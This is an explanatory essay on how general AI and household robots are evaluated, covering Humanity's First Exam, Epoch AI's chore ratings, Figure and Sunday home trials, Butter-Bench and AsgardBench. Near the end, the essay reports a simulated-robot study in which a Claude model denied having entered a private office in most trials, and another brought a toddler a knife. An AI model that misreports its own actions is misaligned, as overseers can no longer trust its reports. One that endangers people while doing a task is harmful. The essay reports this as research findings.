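Writing harder questions creates other problems. The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could already answer. When they released the exam in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, then OpenAI's most powerful model, scored 8%. These scores are a poor measure of how far the models were behind experts. Suppose a model can answer 30% of the questions that experts submit. If the organizers remove every question it gets right, it will score close to zero on the rest, even though the model is the same. Part of any later rise in scores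 may only reverse this effect.

### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues at Google used the same kind of filter on questions that are easy for people. Each original question had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. One picture shows a group of coffee mugs, and the question is how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

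The researchers then wrote close variants of each question, by changing names or rearranging a picture, and kept only those that at least one model also got wrong. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, and the question was kept only if at least three of them solved it. An audit for ambiguous questions and wrong answers then removed almost half of what was left. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Of these questions, 228 are text only and 316 come with an image.

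Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The main measure of consistency is the chance that a model gets every answer right when it takes all four questions in a family four times each. For one family it is

∏ⱼ C(cⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4)

where cⱼ is the number of correct answers out of six on question j, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from n. Suppose a model is right every time on three of the questions and five times out of six on the fourth. It has given 23 correct answers out of 24, or 96%. But C(5, 4) is 5 and C(6, 4) is 15, so its consistency score for the family is only one third.

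The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try, but averaged 86% on consistency. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven points behind it on a single try but 29 points behind on consistency. The weakest of the 18 models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, got 69% on a single try and 19% on consistency.

A large drop is partly arithmetic, since a model has to get 16 answers in a row right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, it would do this only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did much better because its mistakes cluster on a few questions. It answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries, and 97.5% correctly all four times. So the best model varies little between tries, and it nearly always gets the same 2% or so of questions wrong. Other models vary more, and across all 18, random slips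 and consistent failures each explain about half of the shortfall.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the underlying ability, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This standard is generous, since one right answer in 16 tries counts as solving a family, even if the model fails one of the four questions every time.

The description "easy for people" also needs qualifying. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions in the final exam correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores on the whole exam. The selection also favored people, because the researchers had dropped questions that people found hard and kept ones that models had failed. Nobody measured how consistent people are over 16 answers, but they would probably make careless mistakes too.

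#### Where the errors came from

Claude Fable 5.2 sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Gemini 4 Carbon, as a second judge, attributed 72% to visual perception. Humans did not systematically check the labels. Because 58% of the questions had images, the percentage alone overstates the contrast with text. The consistency scores make a cleaner comparison. The top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

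Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency in mathematics and rule-following from 55% to 98%, but in vision only from 67% to 70%. A model can check its arithmetic by redoing it, but thinking longer about a misread picture may not correct the misreading.

People did worst on mathematics and rule-following and best on vision, while models did the reverse. This pattern resembles Moravec's paradox, although no robot was involved. Human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types of question. People and models answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

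A text-only version of the exam would have missed most of these errors, so a high score on a text-only test is poor evidence that a model can interpret a scene. But the weakness showed up on an exam that used only pictures and typed answers, which is a good reason to add images to tests but a much weaker reason to add physical tasks. Simulated homes allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can give the same planner either an image or a written description.

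The exam is also not evidence that text itself is the problem, since models did better on the written questions. But in 8% of all wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after someone had changed the key condition. A person who had memorized the riddle could make the same mistake, but the mistake shows that a correct answer to the standard version can come from memory rather than reasoning.

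The researchers looked for questions that models get wrong, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the question-writing had ended, so for them the exam wasn't simply a list of their own past mistakes. The exam provides very little evidence about a model's ability to do chores, because only 16 of the 544 questions fall under everyday and physical common sense, and every question takes a single reply, so a model never has to detect that its last action went wrong.

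### Whether a fixed test measures intelligence or breadth

Even a written test with no leaks and no mistakes might not measure intelligence. Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions behind the idea that it does:

- **Generality:** a good system does well across a wide range of tasks.
- **Stability:** a fixed set of tasks can stand in for that range.
- **Realism:** success comes from a real inner property called intelligence.

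They accept only generality. For stability, they write

E_S(M) = F((f_M(t))_{t∈S})

where S is the fixed set of tasks, f_M(t) is again model M's performance on task t, and F is a rule for combining the results, such as an average. For realism, they write

E_R(M) = 𝔼_{t∼Q}[g_t(I(M))]

where I(M) is the model's supposed intelligence and g_t converts it into performance on task t, with tasks drawn from the range Q.

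They illustrate the difference with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who believes in stability prepares the robot for handball and badminton only, and it fails at polo. The engineer who believes in realism looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make conflicting demands. The third trains the robot for the whole range of sports and succeeds.

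The polo failure is a fair warning about fixed tests. The case against athletic intelligence is weaker, because the example assumes that the sports conflict too much for one underlying ability to serve them all. We need evidence to tell whether mental tasks conflict in this way, and the broad common factor that Desai and colleagues may have found across 56 benchmarks does not settle the question. The successful engineer also has the advantage of a complete list of the tasks, which no one has in real life.

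A fixed test directly measures performance on its own tasks. Good performance is evidence of breadth if those tasks are a fair sample of a wider range, but treating it as evidence of intelligence requires a further argument about why the system succeeded. For example, the ten-part score of Hendrycks and colleagues measures coverage of different areas and does not require transfer to new conditions, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

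Dhar and colleagues also warn that an average hides which tasks a system fails. Two systems can have the same average although one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. Their remedy is to plot success against difficulty and measure how spread out the successes are:

S_M² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ_M(h) dh

Here ψ_M(h) is the success rate on tasks of difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the successes. They measure generality directly as 1/S_M, so a system that succeeds on tasks up to some difficulty and fails on all harder ones counts as more general than one with scattered successes.

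Generality isn't enough to compare systems by itself. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5. One that solves everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder has a generality of about 1.2, although it can do everything the first can and more. The method also needs a single scale of difficulty, and Humanity's First Exam suggests that this scale would be very different for people and for models.

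All of this also applies to household tests. Suppose the official test of general AI consisted of making coffee, loading a dishwasher and folding laundry. A company could train its robot for those three chores, and the robot might pass but be unable to change a bed. *Physical AI* likewise argues that a longer list of physical tasks does not by itself establish a robot's generality. There is also no guarantee that making coffee and folding laundry depend on a single "practical intelligence", just as there is none for playing handball and polo.

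Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. If a system can't do even one ordinary task that people typically can, that would be enough to deny it a given level. A system that passed most of the tasks, including the new ones, would count as general for practical purposes. Testers could add chores as well as written questions, but they can write a question in minutes, while a chore needs a room, the right objects and a person to put everything back after each attempt.

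## What counts as being able to do a household task

When a company says that its robot can fold laundry, it might mean that the robot once folded a shirt in a laboratory, or that it folds whatever a family puts in front of it, day after day. Such a claim is only useful if it states four things:

- how often the robot finishes the task to an acceptable standard (reliability)
- how long it takes compared with a person (speed)
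- what people have to do before, during and after the task (human help)
- whether it works in homes and with objects that were not in its training data (transfer)

Some robot makers want a similar rule. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%*, Tony Zhao, who runs the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, complained that viewers of robot videos often don't know how many attempts the robot needed or what the test conditions were. Sunday proposed a standard called Solve, under which companies would state which tasks a robot can do, where they tested it, and how much extra training or human help it needs in a new place. Sunday itself judged that its robot already met the standard for folding clothes.

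### How a video can mislead

Of the four, reliability is the easiest to exaggerate, because a company can film many attempts and publish only the best one. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Long, uncut videos are better evidence. Epoch AI singles out an hour of unedited footage in which a humanoid robot from the California company Figure sorted packages, because most robot videos are short and heavily edited.

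Speeding up a video can hide how slowly a robot works. Epoch AI found that videos of robots tidying bedrooms often ran at up to ten times real speed. It also had trouble judging how fast a robot put earphones into their case, because the playback speed kept changing.

People may help a robot out of view, for example by controlling it remotely, or before filming starts. The company Zippy makes robot arms that professional chefs use to cook meat, but in its demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Someone also has to reset the room between attempts, which viewers seldom see.

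Transfer is the hardest to judge from a film, because the film doesn't show what was in the training data. In Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two robots reset a bedroom in under two minutes. They hung up clothes, closed a book, took out trash and made the bed together, and each inferred what the other was about to do by watching it move. The coordination is impressive, but 박 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, notes that the Helix 02 model relied on data from the places where the robots would work, so the film is poor evidence that they could tidy a bedroom that wasn't in that data.

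Robots can also transfer skills to new situations to different degrees. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the key-turning robot, distinguishes between knowing how to pick up an unfamiliar spoon, even one in a pile of dirty dishes, and knowing that clothes belong in the hamper and not on the bed. Epoch AI adds that a familiar object can be in an unfamiliar state. A robot that can load an empty dishwasher may fail with a nearly full one, and dried food is harder to remove than fresh food.

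### Epoch AI's ratings in February 2026

Epoch AI assessed six household tasks in February 2026. It placed each task in one of five categories:

1. **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
2. **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
3. **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled surroundings, with reasonable reliability.
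4. **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in real places, within a limited area or range of work.
5. **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value and acceptable safety and quality.

None of the household tasks got beyond the third category.

| Task | What the robot had to do | Rating | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations | Early research stage | No general robot had made pasta or a salad, or learned new recipes by building on old ones |
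| Clean a kitchen | Load and start the dishwasher, clean and store other items, and clear debris from cooking surfaces | Significant limits in lab | No robot could do all three parts |
| Take out the trash | Remove the bag from its bin, close it and carry it to an outdoor bin | Significant limits in lab | No robot had removed the bag from an indoor bin or closed it |
| Water plants | Use an ordinary watering can on plants and pots of many shapes | Significant limits in lab | Robots spilled water and had not shown transfer to new plants |
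| Fold basic laundry | Fold T-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets and sweaters | Validated in lab | No company had deployed a robot commercially for the full range |
| Tidy a bedroom | Put loose items where they belong and make the bed | Validated in lab | Robots often failed on the first try |

For each task, Epoch AI considered the robot that did best, whatever its shape. The ratings therefore describe the field as a whole, and good ratings for both laundry and tidying would not mean that one robot could do both. Even good ratings on many tasks would not show that any robot has general intelligence, because a different specialized robot could have done best on each task.

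Some of the best evidence was for laundry. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its π0.6 model could also fold 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. However, it took about five times as long as a person on towels and at least ten times as long on jeans.

For tidying, Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model, π0.5, on data from about 104 homes and tested it in homes it had never seen. It performed nearly as well as a comparison model trained directly on the test homes. This comparison separates transfer from reliability, because if both models fail equally often, the unfamiliar home is not causing the failures.

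Physical Intelligence did worse on the "Robot Olympics", a set of everyday challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson had proposed. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that the company tested π0.6 on them, starting with getting through a door. The model's success rate averaged around 52% across the tasks. For most of them, the company had collected under nine hours of task-specific training data. The 52% therefore measures what a broadly trained model can do after some practice at each task, and would probably have been lower without that practice.

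The most reliable result in the household part of the assessment was also the least general. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, at roughly 60% of human speed. Its success rate was 99.4%, or about five failures, which is strong evidence that the hardware and software can keep working.

But every napkin was much like the last, and the robot did not have to find the napkins or decide what to do with them. A machine that could only fold napkins would have scored just as well, so the 99.4% is weak evidence that the robot is general. The same limit applies to DYNA's commercial work, in which its robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten business clients in three months and 99% of the towels met the quality standard. DYNA's demonstrations with unfamiliar shirts, in places such as an office lobby and a parking lot, are better evidence of generality,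 even though they involved far fewer items.

### New results up to December 2026

Since the spring, two companies have published results from homes that were new to their robots. Figure released its Helix 2.5 model on September 17, 2026. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, announced that Figure had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test the model, and posted four hours of footage. The robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds.

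Figure had trained the robots for these three chores elsewhere, but not in the 30 homes. The test compared two versions of the model with the same design and the same training on the chores. One of them had first learned from Index, Figure's large dataset of human behavior. 박 gives the full counts:

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
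| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the cover in place, with the cover spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

A robot that put away 12 of 13 toys got no credit, and an attempt also counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The robot had one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys and crumpled the bedding in no fixed pattern. Figure checked that the toys, towels and bedding it brought were not in the training data for the chores. The beds, sofas and folding surfaces belonged to the homes.

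This is much better evidence than a video because it includes the failures as well as the successes. But Figure trained a separate version of the model for each chore, so the robot did not do all three with a single set of skills. The homes were also rentals, not places where a family was going about its day. *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (极客公园, 2026) describes them as still looking a lot like 30 well-lit show homes.

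Two competitors quickly criticized the result. Zhao pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time and wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, took the figures as proof that systems trained by imitation do not generalize at all, because to him generalizing means working in a new place every time.

Zhao's point is fair, but Ensslen's goes too far. A robot that fails 44% of the time in new homes might fail just as often in the homes where it trained, in which case the problem would be reliability rather than transfer. To tell the two apart, Figure would need the comparison that Physical Intelligence made with π0.5. Figure instead measured how much the Index data helped. Both versions worked in the same unfamiliar homes, and the one with the Index data succeeded almost seven times as often. Even so, Figure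 itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Sunday's results are more reliable but narrower. Its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) without help. 极客公园 warns against comparing this directly with Figure's 62% for towels, because Sunday counted each garment separately, while Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket.

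In the fall, Sunday put its wheeled robot, Memo, into 20 homes new to the robot. The company chose the households from its test program's waiting list and did no extra training for their homes. In *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, 周 (2026) reports that over several weeks Memo handled 1,860 garments in 121 folding sessions, had no hardware failures, and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time.

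The 99.8% is a share of working time, not a success rate. If each session lasted an hour, the remaining 0.2% would total about 15 minutes. 周 reports that the average intervention lasted less than three minutes, so there could have been five or more. A robot may need help for only a moment and still be unable to finish without it. The number of sessions in which someone intervened would be more informative.

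Companies have practical reasons to start with laundry. 凤凰网科技's *数十亿美元机器人公司，为何都盯上了叠衣服？* (2026) cites the roboticist Ayanna Howard, who points out that dropping a garment usually does no damage. A person can also bring the clothes to the robot, so it doesn't have to move around a house full of furniture, pets and children. Folding is therefore a sensible first product, but it leaves out much of what makes household work difficult for a robot.

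Other companies have shown a wider range of skills with less evidence of reliability:

- **Google DeepMind:** Park (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 Can Now Do Your Chores*, describes August videos in which robots folded laundry, picked up objects of different shapes and moved around homes without collisions.
- **1X:** Its humanoid NEO comes with what the company calls basic autonomy, according to Salvador. For unfamiliar or complicated tasks, owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise it.
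- **Taku:** The maker of this robot says it can load washers, fold towels and chop vegetables, ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) reports.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model showed a different kind of transfer when it learned to fold clothes on small, hobby-grade robots and then folded them on two industrial arms. It had used those arms for other tasks but had never seen an example of folding on them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). This is good evidence that the model learned something about folding beyond the movements of one machine.

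Physical Intelligence's customers still adapt its models to their own work. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets them upload data and train the model further for their own robots. A business can do this once and benefit for years, but a family would not want to do it every time it bought new pans.

These results make one of Epoch AI's six ratings out of date. Folding laundry has moved from "validated in lab" to "pilot deployment", because Memo has worked in real homes for weeks on a small scale. The rating for tidying a bedroom is unchanged. Figure has now shown transfer to new homes, which Epoch AI could not find in Figure's earlier demonstrations, but this was a test in rented homes, and the robots put away all the toys only 40% of the time.

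None of the newer results justifies a higher rating for cooking, kitchen cleaning, trash or plants. Chopping vegetables is one step in cooking, and Figure's bedroom film doesn't show that a robot can close a full trash bag and carry it to an outdoor bin. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. This average depends heavily on which tasks it covers, and laundry alone would now make robots look far more capable.

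### A definition of a competent household robot

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett wrote a detailed definition for a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events. The question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, asks whether such a robot will exist before 2030. To count, a robot must meet all of these conditions:

- It does at least five complete chores from a list of six: cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, care of indoor plants and basic pet care.
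- It fails no more than 5% of the time on average when it has full instructions.
- It takes no more than five times as long as people take on average, and its results are at least as good as most people's.
- It works in a variety of homes, gets around furniture and pets, copes with doorways and more than one floor, and handles fragile objects safely.
- It follows instructions, adapts to a household's routines and recognizes dangers such as fire risks.
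- Independent reviews, testimonials or high-quality case studies document its work in real homes.

The first condition is strict because the robot can skip only one chore. If it can't cook, it has to look after a pet, and Barnett's examples of pet care include grooming. "Laundry" covers sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing and putting clothes away, so Memo's folding would be only part of one chore. On the question's page, one commenter thought ironing was the only part of laundry that robots had not yet shown to some degree. Another replied that a polished, edited video is weak evidence that a robot can reliably do any of the others.

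Figure failed 33% of the time at making beds, its best chore, which is more than six times the failure rate Barnett allows. Sunday's 99.1% success rate would meet Barnett's limit if it applied to a whole chore. The time limit is looser, but it would still rule out robots that take ten times as long as a person to fold jeans. Epoch AI's own laundry standard allowed robots to take ten times as long as a person, on the grounds that people can do something else while the robot works.

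Barnett counts a failure only when a person would have to intervene for the robot to finish the chore to a minimum standard. If a robot drops a sock, sees it on the floor and picks it up, it has not failed. This rule is sensible because people drop socks too, and it gives a robot credit for noticing its own mistakes.

The definition sets no limit on price, so a million-dollar robot could qualify. That is reasonable for measuring what machines can do, but less so for predicting whether families will own one. Companies can train for any published list of chores, which weakens the definition as a test of general intelligence. Even so, doing five of the chores in many different homes would be much harder to achieve through narrow training than folding napkins in one place.

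### Why long chores are so hard

A failure rate of 5% sounds generous, but it applies to the whole chore, and small errors add up quickly, as in the ten-step example earlier. With n independent steps, a success rate of p at each and no recovery, the robot finishes with probability

P = pⁿ

Loading a dishwasher might take 20 steps, such as opening the door, pulling out the rack and placing each dish. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82% of the time. To finish 95% of the time, as Barnett requires, it needs about 99.74% per step, or roughly one mistake in 390 steps.

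The same arithmetic can convert a success rate per garment into one for a whole load of washing. At Physical Intelligence's reported rates of 95% for T-shirts and 75% for jeans, a robot would fold a load of ten T-shirts and four pairs of jeans without a failure only about 19% of the time. Memo's sessions averaged about 15 garments, and at 99.1% per garment it would fold 15 without a failure about 87% of the time.

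We can also estimate per-item success rates from Figure's results. If the robot's success on each item is independent, a 62% success rate for a set of four towels implies about 89% per towel (0.62^(1/4) ≈ 0.89), and a 40% success rate for 14 toys implies about 94% per toy. The robot may therefore handle each toy more reliably than each towel. Its overall success rate is lowest for tidying toys, but that test also gives it more chances to fail.

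#### How noticing mistakes changes the result

A person who drops a fork picks it up and carries on. Suppose a robot notices a failed step in time, and is able to undo it, with probability d. If it then gets one more try, its success rate for the step becomes

s = p + (1 − p) × d × p

The first term covers success on the first try, and the second covers failing, catching the failure and succeeding on the second try. For a robot that gets each step right 95% of the time on the first try, the effect on a 20-step chore is large:

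| Failures it catches and can undo | Success per step | Success on the whole chore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.3% | 86% |
| All | 99.75% | 95% |

A robot with a 5% error rate per step can therefore meet Barnett's standard if it notices every mistake and can correct it. Noticing more failures helps more than allowing more tries. If the robot notices 90% of its failures, unlimited tries raise its success on the whole chore only from 86% to about 90%, because it doesn't retry the failures it misses. This is a good reason to treat recovery as a sign of intelligence, since to notice a failure the robot has to know what the result should look like and compare it with what happened.

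Robots already recover from some mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a Helix 2.5 robot that failed to grasp the last object on a living room floor and tried again from another angle. The estimate of 94% per toy includes such retries, so the rate for a first grasp may well be lower. Retries also take time, and Figure's robot had only one minute per toy.

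A robot can refold a towel, but some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. If one in five mistakes is irreversible, even a robot that notices every mistake will finish our 20-step chore only about 79% of the time. Mistakes in cooking are especially hard to fix because the food keeps cooking while the robot tries again. Epoch AI lists such timing constraints among the reasons cooking is so hard.

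Checking a robot's movements for mistakes can also introduce new ones. Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of a vision-language-action model, a system that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Newer supervisors were better at recognizing when a proposed movement would fail, and the strongest ones helped with tasks that the robot model could not do alone. But on manipulation overall, the robot model still did somewhat worse with a supervisor than without one.

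Even a low rate of harmful interruptions matters. The robot that catches 90% of its failures finishes the chore 86% of the time, but it would finish only about 71% of the time if its checking also spoiled 1% of the steps that would have gone well.

All of these calculations assume that steps fail independently, which is rarely true in a real kitchen. A robot might do every step perfectly on 95 days out of 100 and fail every step on the other five because the room is too dark for its cameras, in which case trying again would not help. Its average success rate per step would be 95%, but it would also finish the whole chore 95% of the time, not the 36% calculated for independent failures.

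A single average success rate doesn't show whether a robot fails occasionally in every home or nearly always in certain homes. 极客公园 reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes. If Figure spread its 420 attempts evenly, the robot made 14 attempts per home and could still have failed 13 of them in some homes.

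## Tests of household planning without the motor skill

Some researchers avoid the gripper objection by having software perform the movements in a household task. The model sees the kitchen and chooses a command such as "pick up the mug", and the software carries it out. A low score should then reflect poor perception, planning or memory.

### Butter-Bench

In October 2025, the company Andon Labs published *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), which had language models deliver butter with a real robot. The robot, a TurtleBot 4, is small and wheeled, with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray but no arms. People put the butter on the tray and take it off. Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model to plan and a separate model to move a robot's joints. The TurtleBot is so simple that it needs only the planner.

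At each turn, the model receives the latest pictures, writes out its reasoning and picks one command. It can drive a given distance, turn, go to a point on a map, take a photo, wait, return to the charging dock or exchange messages with people. The robot's own software handles obstacles and tracks its position.

Each model attempted each of the six tasks five times. Three people also operated the robot, using the same commands through a web page. They did not know the tasks or the layout in advance.

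| Task | What the robot had to do | Best model score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Go to the exit and find some delivered packages | 100% (three models) | 100% |
| Infer | Say which package probably contains butter, from clues such as a "keep refrigerated" label | 80% (Grok 4) | 100% |
| Notice absence | Bring butter to a user, notice that the user has left their desk, and ask or look elsewhere | 0% | 100% |
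| Wait | Deliver the butter and stay until the user confirms taking it | 20% (three models) | 67% |
| Plan a route | Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four meters | 60% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 100% |
| Whole delivery | Collect butter in the kitchen, deliver it and return to the dock within 15 minutes | 40% (four models) | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the models, 40%, while people averaged 95%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 37%, GPT-5 30%, Grok 4 23% and Llama 4 Maverick 7%. Taking the best model's score on each task gives an average of 50%. The ranking of the models is uncertain, because Gemini's 40% is 12 successes in 30 attempts and GPT-5's 30% is nine. The gap between models and people is much too large to be due to chance, although only three people took part.

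#### Why the models failed

Sharrock and colleagues read the models' reasoning and identified five kinds of failure: misusing the commands, misreading the map, missing social cues, misreading pictures and making imprecise small movements. No single kind explained all the low scores. GPT-5 mainly had trouble with pictures, for example, and Claude Opus 4.1 with social cues.

The scores can understate or overstate a model's planning ability. In one attempt to find the butter, Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right bag as the likely one and turned the robot for a better view, but it turned too far, overcorrected, lost sight of the packages and gave up without answering. On the route task, models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, ignoring the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude Opus 4.1's 60% score on that task to luck, because failed attempts sometimes let the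 robot drift around the corner until the kitchen was in range.

The waiting task has a different problem, because the instruction was to deliver the butter and head back to charge, and it didn't mention waiting. Grok 4 sent the robot back to its dock six seconds after announcing a delivery, but people also failed a third of the time, and the paper elsewhere gives their success rate on tasks with a confirmation as only 50%. One more sentence of instructions might have prevented most of these failures. The task with the absent user is much better evidence of a real weakness, since the models failed all 30 attempts and the people never failed.

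The model also still had to control some of the robot's movement by deciding how far to drive and turn. During testing, one model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to people, and drove it off the edge. Andon Labs wrote that its robot could solve math problems that nobody at the company could, but kept driving off the stairs when asked to clean the office. Part of the trouble was that the model didn't know its robot had wheels, and it began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it.

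#### Training for embodied reasoning

One of the six models, Gemini ER 1.5, is a version of Gemini that Google DeepMind trained further to reason about physical scenes. It scored 27%, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues concluded that this training did not improve performance on their test.

The result shows no benefit from the training, but it is weak evidence that there was none. Gemini ER 1.5 succeeded only four fewer times than Gemini 2.5 Pro, eight against 12. Google also did not say whether it built Gemini ER 1.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro or on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the model's speed is closer to Flash's. If it was Flash, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of size. Gemini ER 1.5 also failed three whole deliveries because it asked too many questions, and it would have scored 37% if those had succeeded.

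#### How far the 2025 scores still apply

All six models date from 2025, and language models have since become much better at controlling robots. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, used a cheap robot arm to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference image. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on real robot arms and found that performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October. But the models were still not precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions.

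These results mostly concern moving objects, so we can't convert them into a new Butter-Bench score. But they are a good reason to treat the 40% as a record of what models could do in fall 2025.

### AsgardBench

*AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, also removes the need to steer the virtual body. It has 108 tasks in simulated homes, nearly all of them in kitchens. The model chooses from 12 commands, including FIND, PICKUP, CLEAN and PUT. FIND moves the body to the right place in front of an object, and PUT chooses a cupboard or drawer with enough room.

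The same instruction can require different actions depending on what the model sees. For example, one task is to drink coffee from a mug, wash the mug and put it away. The mug may be clean or dirty, and it may already have coffee in it. At each turn, the model writes a plan for all the remaining steps, but the simulator carries out only the first step. The model then gets pictures from before and after the action, along with the word "success" or "failure", and writes the plan again.

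In one example, the first plan is to put the mug in the coffee machine. A picture then shows that the mug is dirty, so the model has to add a trip to the sink. A model that followed a memorized recipe would skip this step and use the dirty mug. The next picture shows other things in the sink, so the model has to clear those out before washing the mug.

The researchers ended an attempt if the model got stuck in a loop, tried ten impossible actions in a row or used too many steps. The absolute limit for most tasks was twice the length of a known solution. In kitchens, the model also had to leave the refrigerator closed and the faucet off.

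#### What happens without pictures or feedback

Tupini and colleagues repeated the test without the pictures, and for some models they also changed the feedback. The table gives success rates for six of the nine models, with a dash where they did not run the test.

| Model | Pictures, with "success" or "failure" | Pictures, no feedback | No pictures, with "success" or "failure" | No pictures, with reasons for failures |
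|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | – | 36.1% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | – | 35.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | – | 25.0% | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68.8% | 55.2% | 21.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 32.4% | 26.9% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 21.3% | 4.2% | 8.6% |

Every model in the table did less than half as well without pictures, which shows that the models were using them. It doesn't show that text can't describe a kitchen, because the text-only version removed the pictures without describing them. The model had only a list of objects, the simulator's rules and a record of its own actions, none of which would reveal that a mug was dirty. Claude Opus 4.5 still succeeded more than a third of the time, perhaps partly because a model can wash every dish without knowing which ones are dirty.

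Removing "success" and "failure" lowered scores less. Kimi K2.5 lost about 14 points, partly because some changes are hard to see in this simulator, where a toaster looks almost the same on and off.

When Qwen3-VL was told why an action failed, for example that a mug has to be in the sink before the model can clean it, it did better without pictures than it had with pictures and only a "success" or "failure" message. Helpful error messages can therefore hide poor perception. For Kimi K2.5, however, pictures helped far more than explanations. Tupini and colleagues point out that on some older household tests, such as ALFWorld, models without pictures do about as well as models with them.

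*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) compares writing with perception more directly, using newer models. It tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then as tasks for a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misunderstood their surroundings in the robot tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations.

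The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. But the contrast fits Brooks's point about the monkey and the bananas, since whoever writes a scenario has already picked out what matters in the scene. Perception doesn't explain every failure, since Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

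### Composite tasks in a simulated home

In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the defining feature of general AI is the ability to do tasks that combine many skills. They based eight such tasks on what children learn to do by age six and tested 17 models on them.

Each model controlled a virtual person through ready-made commands, such as one for walking to an object and picking it up. The model received views of the room in three directions at once and, for most tasks, a written list of objects with their colors and positions.

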